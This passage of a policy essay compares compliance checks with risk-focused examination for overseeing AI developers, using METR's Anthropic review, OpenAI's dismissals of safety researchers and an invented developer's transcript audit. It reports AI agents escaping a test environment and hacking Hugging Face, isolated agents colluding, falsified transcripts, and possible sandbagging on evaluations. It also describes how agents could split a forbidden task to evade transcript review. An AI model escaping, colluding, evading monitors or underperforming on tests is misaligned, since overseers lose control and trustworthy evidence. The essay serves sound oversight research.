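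Publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk METR was studying, which is a reasonable argument for keeping some evidence from the public. It is a weaker argument for keeping that evidence from a government official or a second evaluator who has promised confidentiality. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### The claim METR challenged

In its public August report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and internal systems (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It also said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

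METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

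METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess of 1.97. But Anthropic's threshold was a factor of two, so readers most needed to know that the company might already have crossed it. A compliance-checking examiner who compared the estimate with the threshold would have found nothing wrong.

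METR agreed with Anthropic that the models covered by the report, which ran to 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The dispute was therefore about how openly Anthropic had described its uncertainty.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

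Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and revised its account of the threshold in successive filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. According to Zinner, it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

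On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned only that model.

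The dates don't show that METR caused the change. Three days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had warned in a filing that it was close to the threshold. But METR had been interviewing Anthropic's staff since August, and Anthropic must have seen the assessment before publication to redact it, so METR could still have influenced the filing. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, because investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares. It may have reached the same conclusion from its own data.

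A company can act earlier if it relies on expectations, because it can't detect a speedup in research from test scores until that research has produced a model.

However, a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. An examiner who returned each year could record the company's forecasts and compare them with what happened, but a reader of the filing can't.

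For this stage, the policy commits Anthropic to plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by both staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans to test systematically whether its models behave as intended, and to report on its progress and have outsiders review the reports. On 10 November Anthropic wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more. A bank supervisor could turn such plans into supervisory findings with deadlines, but METR can only ask about them.

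### How METR's position differed from a bank examiner's

The table compares METR's assessment with an examination by the Federal Reserve.

| | Federal Reserve examination | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scope | Examiners choose what to examine and record their reasons in a scope memorandum. | METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the subject. |
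| Right of access | Examiners can read internal documents and interview staff at any level. | Anthropic gave access voluntarily and could refuse requests. |
| Direct testing | Examiners check original records, such as loan files. | METR reanalysed Anthropic's data but did not test unreleased models. |
| Control over publication | The Federal Reserve writes the report and keeps its ratings confidential. | METR published its conclusions, and Anthropic could redact the evidence. |
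| Power to require correction | Supervisors can issue findings and begin enforcement. | METR had none. |

METR most resembled a bank examiner in its freedom to choose its methods. Its staff rejected some of Anthropic's wording and tried different assumptions. But a developer that agrees to a study of research speed can still refuse a study of its security or its executives' pay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's directors, could order a review that managers did not want. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust may request an outside review but had not done so.

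The terms also changed between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses another part of the August report. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require redactions. A company can withdraw this kind of access, whereas the EU's AI Office has a legal right to request documents.

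Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which helps meet this standard. But it acknowledges receiving access and free model use from several developers, and it could not repeat this kind of assessment without their permission. An evaluator that takes no money may therefore still hesitate to offend a company. METR nevertheless criticised Anthropic's August report.

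METR did little direct testing in the November assessment. Its reanalysis could show that a conclusion depended on a doubtful assumption, but probably would not have shown that someone had run the original tests badly. To check that, METR's staff would have had to rerun some of the tests on an unreleased model and compare the scores, much as a bank examiner compares her own loan ratings with the bank's.

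In separate work, METR has tested some of Anthropic's safeguards more directly, which gives stronger evidence about them than reading the company's descriptions. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Bank examiners publish much less than METR does. They can keep a bank's rating secret because they don't need public support to require the bank to improve. METR's influence depends almost entirely on persuading the company and the public readers of its reviews, so redactions weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank supervisor.

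Persuasion can sometimes be enough. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make in response. But METR could not compel those changes, and in November it again objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence on the subject. Legal powers would help only if officials used them in time, which the regulators supervising Silicon Valley Bank failed to do.

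### OpenAI's dismissals and candour with reviewers

METR's interviews at Anthropic were useful because employees described causes that the data could not show, including some that had nothing to do with AI. Interviews are much less useful if employees fear losing their jobs for saying too much, a concern raised by a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

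OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information they had mishandled.

The researchers rejected this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. The researchers also feared that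 OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee may have permission to speak to an outside reviewer and still share something they should not. Companies also have good reason to protect what they share, because a reviewer's security can fail. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

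Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs over how they handled information, and that at least one of the cases reportedly involved METR. They don't know exactly where the company drew the line, so the safest response is to tell reviewers less. A reviewer might not notice, since an employee who is withholding something can give the same short answer as one who has nothing to report.

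On 22 October, after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week outside test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in the system. The test may have taken place before the dismissals, so its publication is little evidence of how freely staff have spoken since.

A bank examiner who doubts that managers are being candid can do more direct testing, but a private reviewer needs the company's permission for extra tests, and a company that is hiding something is unlikely to give it. The reviewer can publish her doubts or withdraw, but she still wouldn't learn what the company left out.

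The company and the reviewer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before a review begins, which subjects staff may discuss, what they must remove from documents and who decides unclear cases. The reviewer could also insist on interviewing employees without their managers present. Such an agreement would protect the company too, because the company could discipline someone for a genuine leak under a rule that employees and reviewers already knew.

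## One AI developer examined both ways

Larkmoor is an invented AI developer. It sells access to one model and uses a stronger, unreleased one for its own research. In that research, AI agents write code and run experiments on the company's computers. Each agent leaves a transcript, a record of its instructions, reasoning and actions. Over the past three months, ten employees have marked 20,000 transcripts "reviewed, no problem". Larkmoor promises in its published safety framework to test the unreleased model for cyberattack skills and to review the agents' transcripts.

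Suppose two examiners visit Larkmoor, one to check compliance and one to carry out a risk-focused examination. Both have a legal right to see internal records and issue findings. Their findings are invented too, but the requirements resemble real ones and the arithmetic would apply to any developer.

### A clean compliance check

Larkmoor meets all ten items below. The first eight are adapted from California's *SB 53* (2025). The last two check whether Larkmoor keeps promises made in its own framework, as the law requires. The version numbers in the fourth item come from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice.

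| Item | Evidence the examiner accepts | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Larkmoor's safety framework is on its website | The web page | Whether staff use it |
| 2. The framework covers the ten subjects in the law | A passage on each | Whether the methods work |
| 3. Managers reviewed the framework in the past year | Dated minutes | How hard they looked |
| 4. Larkmoor published each material change, with reasons, within 30 days | A change log with dates and version numbers | Whether the changes weakened it |
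| 5. A report on risks accompanied the latest public model | A publication date no later than the release | Whether the assessments were sound |
| 6. The state received a summary of risks from internal use every three months | Receipts | What the summaries left out |
| 7. Larkmoor reported every critical safety incident within 15 days | An incident log, which is empty | Whether staff would notice an incident |
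| 8. Larkmoor explained its redactions and kept the originals | The explanations and two originals | Whether other redactions hid bad news |
| 9. Staff tested the unreleased model for cyberattack skills before using it | Dated results: it solved 11 of 40 tasks, and the limit is 20 | Whether a harder try would raise the score |
| 10. Staff reviewed the agents' transcripts | A log with a name, a date and a "no problem" mark for each of the 20,000 | Whether anyone read them |

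The clean result shows that Larkmoor keeps its deadlines, has made public commitments and can name the person who cleared each transcript. If a clearance later proves false, an investigator will know whom to ask. A developer that failed several of these items would probably have deeper problems too.

But some of the evidence is easy to produce. METR (2025) has released a sample framework for a hypothetical developer into the public domain, with example wording and placeholders. It is a useful starting point for a careful company, but a company could also copy most of the headings in an afternoon without much thought. The empty incident log is weak evidence too. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is generally a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so Larkmoor's log could be empty even if its weights had been stolen.

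The examiner could have learned more from the numbers she already had. To clear 20,000 transcripts in 60 working days, each of the ten reviewers must clear about 33 a day, or one every 14 minutes. This is possible if the transcripts are short, but no item on the list requires her to calculate this rate or find out how long the transcripts are.

### Ranking Larkmoor's risks

The risk-focused examiner starts as a bank examiner would, by ranking the company's activities and making a first guess about the controls over each.

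| Activity | Risk before controls | First view of the controls | Planned testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using the unreleased model for research | High | Uncertain: the main evidence is Larkmoor's own review | Read transcripts, repeat an evaluation |
| Storing the models' weights | High | Strong: outsiders tried to break in last spring and failed | Retest two of the controls |
| Selling access to the public model | Moderate | Acceptable | Check a small sample of blocked requests |
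| Using AI for office work | Low | Acceptable | Read the internal audit report |

She has good reason to put the research agents first. METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. The companies volunteered and could withdraw without any announcement, so the findings may not apply to a developer that would refuse such an assessment.

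### Judging the controls on internal deployment

The examiner asks who can start an agent, what the agent can reach and who can stop it. Any researcher can start an agent, which then has the same access as that researcher. The security team can stop every agent within ten minutes, and system logs from a drill in March confirm this.

The transcript review is less convincing. A reviewer says that another AI model summarises each transcript, and that she opens the original only if the summary worries her. This explains the 14 minutes, but it also means the review depends mostly on the summaries.

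The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident gives her a reason to doubt them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied on AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). The AI made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A summariser that does this would be least reliable when an agent had a plausible excuse for breaking a rule.

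It also seems odd that reviewers found no problem in any of 20,000 transcripts. With the security chief's permission, the examiner slips ten altered transcripts into the queue, each containing an obvious breach of company rules. The reviewers catch six. Ten transcripts are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but four missed breaches this obvious are enough for her to stop relying on the review, so she will have to read some transcripts herself.

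### How many transcripts to read

Let *p* be the share of the 20,000 transcripts that reviewers wrongly cleared, and *n* the number the examiner picks at random. The chance that any one pick is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share wrongly cleared | Number among 20,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 150 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
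|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 95% | About 150 |
| 1% | 200 | 78% | About 300 |
| 0.2% | 40 | 26% | About 1,500 |

If she reads 150 transcripts and finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly confident that reviewers wrongly cleared fewer than 2%. She can't conclude that they made no mistakes, because even if the list had 40 wrongly cleared transcripts, about three out of four samples of this size would include none of them. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a manual for US bank examiners, warns that only a test of every item can rule out errors.

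The manual turns the formula round to find the sample size, where *C* is the confidence the examiner wants:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The manual lists sample sizes for error rates as low as 1%, and its largest sample is 459. Bank examiners who need to detect rarer errors must ask the agency's economists for help. An examiner who used these sample sizes at an AI developer would therefore be accepting a tolerance for errors suited to loan files.

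The number of transcripts on the list has little effect on the sample size needed. In one of the OCC's examples, a sample of about 30 is enough to test 20,000 loans for an error rate of 10%. *Appendix C* (1995), from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which used to supervise savings institutions, gives a correction for list size that would reduce Larkmoor's sample only from 1,500 to about 1,400.

### When the formula misleads

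The formula works only if the examiner picks individual transcripts at random. If Larkmoor picks them for her, or she takes the shortest ones, the percentages are not valid. If she pulls 15 batches of ten and the mistakes cluster in one reviewer's work, she has closer to 15 independent chances to find them than 150.

She must also recognise a bad transcript when she reads it. If she notices only 70% of bad transcripts, her chance of finding one falls from 95% to 88% when 2% of transcripts are bad, and from 26% to 19% when 0.2% are. The sample she needs in the second case rises from 1,500 to about 2,100.

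The list must be complete and the transcripts accurate. To check this at Larkmoor, she could pick some agent runs from the record of computer use and look for their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did something similar by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that sent them. They concluded that their set covered well over 95% of the relevant message activity. But most of the transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and the investigators estimated that more than 7% contained some falsified entries.

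Rare, severe failures are much harder to find this way. Suppose one agent copied the unreleased model's weights to an outside server and a reviewer cleared its transcript. That transcript could matter more than the other 19,999, but a sample of 150 has a 0.75% chance of including it, and a sample of 1,500 has a 7.5% chance. The examiner would have to read 19,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

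A bank examiner can seek out the largest loans, but Larkmoor does not rank its transcripts by how much harm the agent could have done, so the examiner there has to rank them herself. She adds 50 transcripts from agents that had access to the weights or to the monitoring system.

An invented example in the OCC's manual shows how useful this can be. Examiners look at 24 loans out of 100, including all four in the riskiest categories. They find mistakes in all four and in only one of the other 20. But the manual forbids them to estimate the overall error rate from loans they chose by judgement. Larkmoor's examiner must likewise keep the 50 she chose separate from the 150 chosen at random.

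She can also search all 20,000 transcripts for commands that access the weights, but the search will miss any commands she didn't think to look for. OpenAI used a simple text search to find most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied.

### Results and findings

The random sample contains three wrongly cleared transcripts. In each, an agent had used a password without permission. Three in 150 is 2%, but because the sample is small, she can say with 95% confidence only that the true share is below about 5%, or 1,000 transcripts. The 50 chosen transcripts contain no further breaches.

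She does not read the other 19,800 herself. The OCC tells examiners that once they have identified a deficiency and its likely cause, the bank should use its own resources to find out how far the deficiency extends. Otherwise, examiners would do the most work for the firm with the worst records.

She also asks two engineers to repeat the cyberattack evaluation. With Larkmoor's settings, the model solves 12 of the 40 tasks, close to the 11 Larkmoor reported. The engineers then give it better tools and more attempts, and it solves 23, over the limit of 20. Even that result may be too low if the model recognised the test and held back.

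*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of private audit. At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of a company's evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described. Larkmoor would pass that test, even though its model is more capable than the company's own limit allows. An examiner needs the second run to learn about the model as well as the staff's honesty.

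She writes two findings:

1. Reviewers cleared at least three transcripts in which agents had broken company rules. Larkmoor's evidence does not support its conclusion that the agents caused no problems. Within 60 days, it must recheck all the transcripts by a method that catches the altered ones, and explain why the first review failed.
2. Larkmoor tested the unreleased model with too little effort to show that it was below the cyberattack limit. It must apply the restrictions its framework sets for a model above the limit now, and submit an improved evaluation within 30 days.

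In both findings she criticises the company's evidence, as METR did in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's report, and she does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. A company can answer such a criticism with better evidence, whereas an argument about the probability of a catastrophe may never be settled.

### A new hazard that is not on the checklist

Now suppose that, a month before the examinations, Larkmoor began running 300 agents at once and gave them a shared storage folder where they can leave one another notes. The agents could divide a forbidden task into steps so small that each transcript looks harmless.

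Larkmoor still meets all ten items, because none of them covers this problem. A bigger sample would not help either, because the formula counts mistakes visible in a single transcript. Here there may be none, so someone who read all 20,000 transcripts one at a time could still miss the problem.

The risk-focused examiner has a better chance because she asks what has changed since the last quarter. When a researcher mentions the 300 agents, she asks what they share, then collects the transcripts from one afternoon of every agent that accessed the folder and reads them together. But this depends on the researcher mentioning the change and the examiner seeing why it matters. Another examiner might write down "more agents" and ask nothing further.

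A similar case occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. A regulator could have added an item about shared storage to its checklist the following month, which would have helped at every developer except OpenAI, where the problem first appeared.

A more general item would do better. Under its chapter of the Code of Practice, the European Commission expects developers to define "trigger points" for extra evaluations, such as an increase in computing power or a change in what a model can do or who can use it. An examiner could require Larkmoor to list every new way it had used the model, with a risk assessment dated before each use began. She could check this without knowing about the hazard in advance. The requirement would make Larkmoor's staff consider the shared folder, though they might still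 assess it poorly.

### Good policies that staff ignore

Now suppose the original facts are the same, except that Larkmoor has an impressive 40-page manual for reviewing transcripts. Under the manual, two trained people must read each transcript in full, and a committee meets weekly to consider anything suspicious. The staff ignore the manual. They opened only 3,100 of the 20,000 transcripts, and on the last evening of the quarter someone ran a script that marked the rest "reviewed, no problem".

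An examiner who reviews only policies will probably rate the controls as strong after reading the manual and interviewing the head of safety, who believes that everyone follows it. She may then decide she needs to read fewer transcripts.

An examiner can find the problem almost at once by checking the records. She picks five transcripts at random and looks up who opened them and when. If staff opened only 15.5% of the transcripts, the chance that they opened all five is less than 1 in 10,000. She does not need to understand the transcripts or know what a good review looks like.

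The examiner would have missed this with the original checklist too, because she accepted the "no problem" mark as proof under its tenth item. She would have caught it if the item had required access records. A full risk-focused examination would also catch it if it included the direct testing that supervisors at RBS largely left out.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish their two lowest levels of audit in a similar way. At the lowest level, auditors test the model but largely accept what the company tells them, so they can miss gaps between its documents and its practice. At the next level, they can find such gaps, but only in the areas they examine.

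### Staff time and skills

The table estimates the work in person-days of eight hours, using the original facts.

| Work | Compliance check | Risk-focused examination |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 15 |
| Records, interviews and controls | 5 | 25 |
| Reading 200 transcripts | 0 | 50 |
| Repeating one evaluation | 0 | 30 |
| Writing and reviewing the conclusions | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 140 |

The compliance figure is based on half a day per item. The larger figure is based on two hours per transcript, with help from AI and including a second opinion on doubtful cases, plus two engineers spending three weeks on the evaluation. Both figures depend on Larkmoor keeping orderly records and giving access on the first day. Neither includes computing costs or the work of following up on findings.

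One careful person who knows the law and can search a log could do the compliance check in two weeks. The risk-focused examination would take five people nearly six weeks: an experienced lead examiner, a security specialist, two engineers who can run capability evaluations, and someone used to reading agents' transcripts. They would occasionally need help from a statistician. The engineers would be the hardest to hire.

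The reading time is the least certain figure. If each transcript took six hours to read instead of two, the total would rise from 140 days to 240. At two hours each, reading 1,500 random transcripts instead of 150 would raise the total to nearly 480 days.

AI can make the reading much faster. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, or at most 18 person-days on site, not counting any work they did elsewhere. They interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. Without AI, they could not have covered so much material in the time, but they had to trust many conclusions they could not check. They had planned to stay for two days, but they returned twice and substantially revised their report after each return visit. An examiner should leave time in her schedule for return visits and revisions.

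The total of 140 days may be too low. At an assumed $2,500 a day, the examination would cost $350,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their second level might cost $1 million or more, though that audit would cover more of the company. Larkmoor's examiner also planned very little testing of its public model, and she would need more days if her first view of those controls proved wrong.

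## Whether fast change favours risk-focused examination

AI is changing faster than banking was when the Federal Reserve told its examiners to read fewer loan files. Supporters of risk-focused examination consider this one of their best arguments, because a requirement written for this year's models may miss the dangers of next year's, while an examiner who can ask about anything can change her questions as the technology changes. The argument is sound for only some requirements. Fast change also makes an examiner's conclusions go out of date sooner, and she has no agreed measure of safety to check them against.

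### The case for giving supervisors discretion

Wills considers supervision most suitable where regulators are uncertain about the risks and need to build expertise. Officials could start by collecting information and spreading good safety practices among developers, without imposing rigid rules. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release or require changes to a model.

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its goal, the goal outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks supervision of the most advanced AI developers meets these conditions. He would forbid activities such as training a very large model unless the developer submits to supervision, but a law could also give officials a right to inspect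 without requiring developers to get permission first.

Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills's work and argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which officials follow a particular company all year. He points out that companies can prepare for a predictable check. If a regulator always tested a model's safeguards with the same list of dangerous requests, a developer could train the model to refuse those and neglect similar ones. An official who can ask for any document or test is harder to prepare for. Bennett admits that he doesn't know what makes an industry prone to gaming checks this way, but AI developers have enough money at stake to motivate it.

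Bennett also argues that supervisors learn by hearing how a company makes decisions and asking questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" This supervision is expensive, so it suits industries with few firms, where accidents can do serious harm. He counts 54 nuclear power plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest programme, and three to six American frontier AI companies. He cautions that governments may supervise nuclear power and finance closely for political reasons rather than because it works best.

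### Why some rules date faster than others

A threshold in a Californian bill, SB 1047, shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, on the assumption that more training made a model more capable and possibly more dangerous. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when given more time to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

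Even counting the operations is difficult, because a developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a training run that failed halfway. Lawmakers would have to decide whether those operations count, and a company could arrange its work to stay just below the limit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. This rule is also specific, but it should last longer because it doesn't depend on how engineers build models. A deadline for reporting a security breach should last longer still. Rules go out of date fastest when they refer to something engineers are working to change, such as a training method, a test or a level of ability.

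A government could also respond to fast change by writing rules faster. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that law should provide ways to generate and implement rules, as well as the rules themselves. If a regulator could revise a testing requirement in a month, there would be less reason to leave testing to each examiner's judgment. But someone would still have to notice that the old requirement had stopped working, and an examiner inside the company is well placed to do so.

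### When a regulator can rely on a firm's own plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer ask when a government should require firms to make their own plans instead of telling them which equipment to install or setting limits on the harm they cause. Their answer depends on how easily the regulator can measure the harm and how much firms and their technology vary.

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
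|---|---|---|
| Harm is easy to measure | Require particular equipment or limit the harm | Limit the harm |
| Harm is hard to measure | Require particular equipment | Require firms to plan and manage the risk |

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in the last group. They emphasise the variety of its uses, from cars to social media to hiring software, and of the harms that follow. A ban on using race as a variable, for example, may not prevent discrimination if a model can infer race from postcodes. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road, and required risk management to a leash, which allows movement but works only while someone holds it.

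Variety among developers is a weaker reason for risk-focused examination of the few companies that build the most advanced models, since their methods are broadly similar. But those methods change quickly, and nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe as an inspector measures smoke from a chimney. These developers therefore still fit Coglianese and Lazer's conditions.

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a firm will plan honestly. Coglianese and Lazer model planning in two stages. A firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, *C*, and then whether to carry out the plan. Planning reveals *M*, the firm's gain or loss from carrying it out. Without regulation, the firm plans only if its expected gain, *E*(*M*), exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan only if *M* is positive. Where planning looks too expensive and the plan would lose money, the regulator has to enforce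 both stages. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case.

Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million, so it expects $100,000 and will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a public benefit that the regulator will force the firm to provide at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected gain becomes an expected loss:

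(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The firm is then better off not looking. An AI developer faces a similar incentive if it must restrict any model that proves too good at cyberattacks, because a half-hearted capability evaluation is less likely to trigger the restriction. An examiner who checks only whether the developer responded properly to its own results would strengthen this incentive, so she also has to check how thoroughly it tested the model.

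The regulator therefore needs enough access to re-examine the firm's data, enough skill to tell whether the plan follows from the data, and some way to confirm that staff carry out the plan. The US Department of Agriculture lacked the necessary skill after it began requiring meat plants to write food safety plans in the 1990s. It kept inspectors in the plants, as the law required, but Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 GAO report that found the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans or judge microbial contamination.

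Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after planning became mandatory for food firms. They also warn that firms may "go through the motions" unless regulators or outside auditors check on them. They suggest more frequent monitoring, or even approval of the firm's plan, where an AI system has caused trouble before.

### How quickly an examination goes out of date

Recent test scores give a rough idea of how much can change between examinations. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's.

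| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | 8 |

The earlier scores come from the papers that introduced the tests: Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz reports the later ARC scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic published the later Remote Labor score in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

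In November 2025, AI agents could rarely complete a freelance project to a professional standard. A year later, the best could do so about two times in five. American bank examiners traditionally visited once a year, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals require a compliance audit every three years. If AI developers were examined every three years, all three tests could have appeared between two visits, and models could have made most of their progress on them in the same period.

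These scores exaggerate the change in some ways. Researchers design new tests to be hard for current models, so scores start near zero and have room to rise. Solving puzzles is also different from attacking a power grid, so a score 30 times higher does not mean 30 times the danger. But the scores show that a safeguard designed for an agent that usually fails may soon have to contain one that often succeeds. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled is another reason to expect examiners' conclusions to go out of date quickly.

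If an examiner visits at regular intervals, her latest conclusions are on average half an interval old. With visits every three years, their average age is 18 months, which is also the time between the two ARC-AGI-2 scores in the table. With annual visits it is six months, and with quarterly visits about six weeks.

An examiner's conclusions go out of date at different rates. A finding that a model cannot write working attack software may last a few months, while a finding that the head of sales can overrule the safety team may hold until the company reorganises. The Federal Reserve relied on this difference in 1996, when it reasoned that a bank's controls would change more slowly than its trading positions. This reasoning is weaker for AI developers because their controls depend on immature methods. Schuett and colleagues describe the evaluation of dangerous capabilities as "currently more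 art than science". An examiner who approved a developer's testing methods last year may find that better methods have since made them inadequate.

### What continuous contact would add

Under Bennett's proposal, officials would combine frequent reports and regular meetings with occasional detailed examinations. The main benefit would be learning about changes when they happen. Suppose a developer puts a stronger model into internal use every three months. An examiner who visited once a year would be there for at most one of the four launches, while an official who received notice of each could decide which ones to examine. This notice would matter more than a permanent office at the developer, which Bennett considers unnecessary most of the time because British bank supervisors tend to work without one.

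Some of the contact could be automated, for example by having a developer send the regulator daily figures from its monitoring systems. But Bennett notes that automated monitoring requires standardised data and misses some of the unexpected things people discover in conversation. A new use of agents might not appear in any of the figures the regulator had asked for.

More contact doesn't ensure better understanding. The FSA held 119 "close and continuous" meetings with RBS before the bank failed. Under the older method of meat inspection, inspectors were in the plants continuously, but looking at and smelling carcasses was a poor way to detect microbes. An official who spends every day at an AI developer without reading transcripts or repeating tests could similarly learn a lot about the developer and still miss important risks.

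Noticing a problem early does not help much if officials are slow to act. Silicon Valley Bank went 16 months without correcting the liquidity problems that examiners had found. AI agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in less time than that. A supervisor of AI developers would need deadlines of weeks for serious findings and the authority to restrict a model while the company made corrections.

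### Judging safety without an agreed measure

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage, and banks calculate how much they could lose on their trades. Bennett acknowledges that AI developers have no agreed equivalent. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, and good rules are indeed hard to write for risks that nobody can measure.

But the examiner has the same difficulty. Supervisors can learn from examinations only if they sometimes find out that they were mistaken. An examiner who thinks a bank approves loans carelessly can later count how many borrowers failed to pay. If she decides that an AI developer's protection against a catastrophe is satisfactory, years without a catastrophe will be very weak evidence that she was right. Another examiner might reach the opposite conclusion from the same documents, and neither could prove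 the other wrong.

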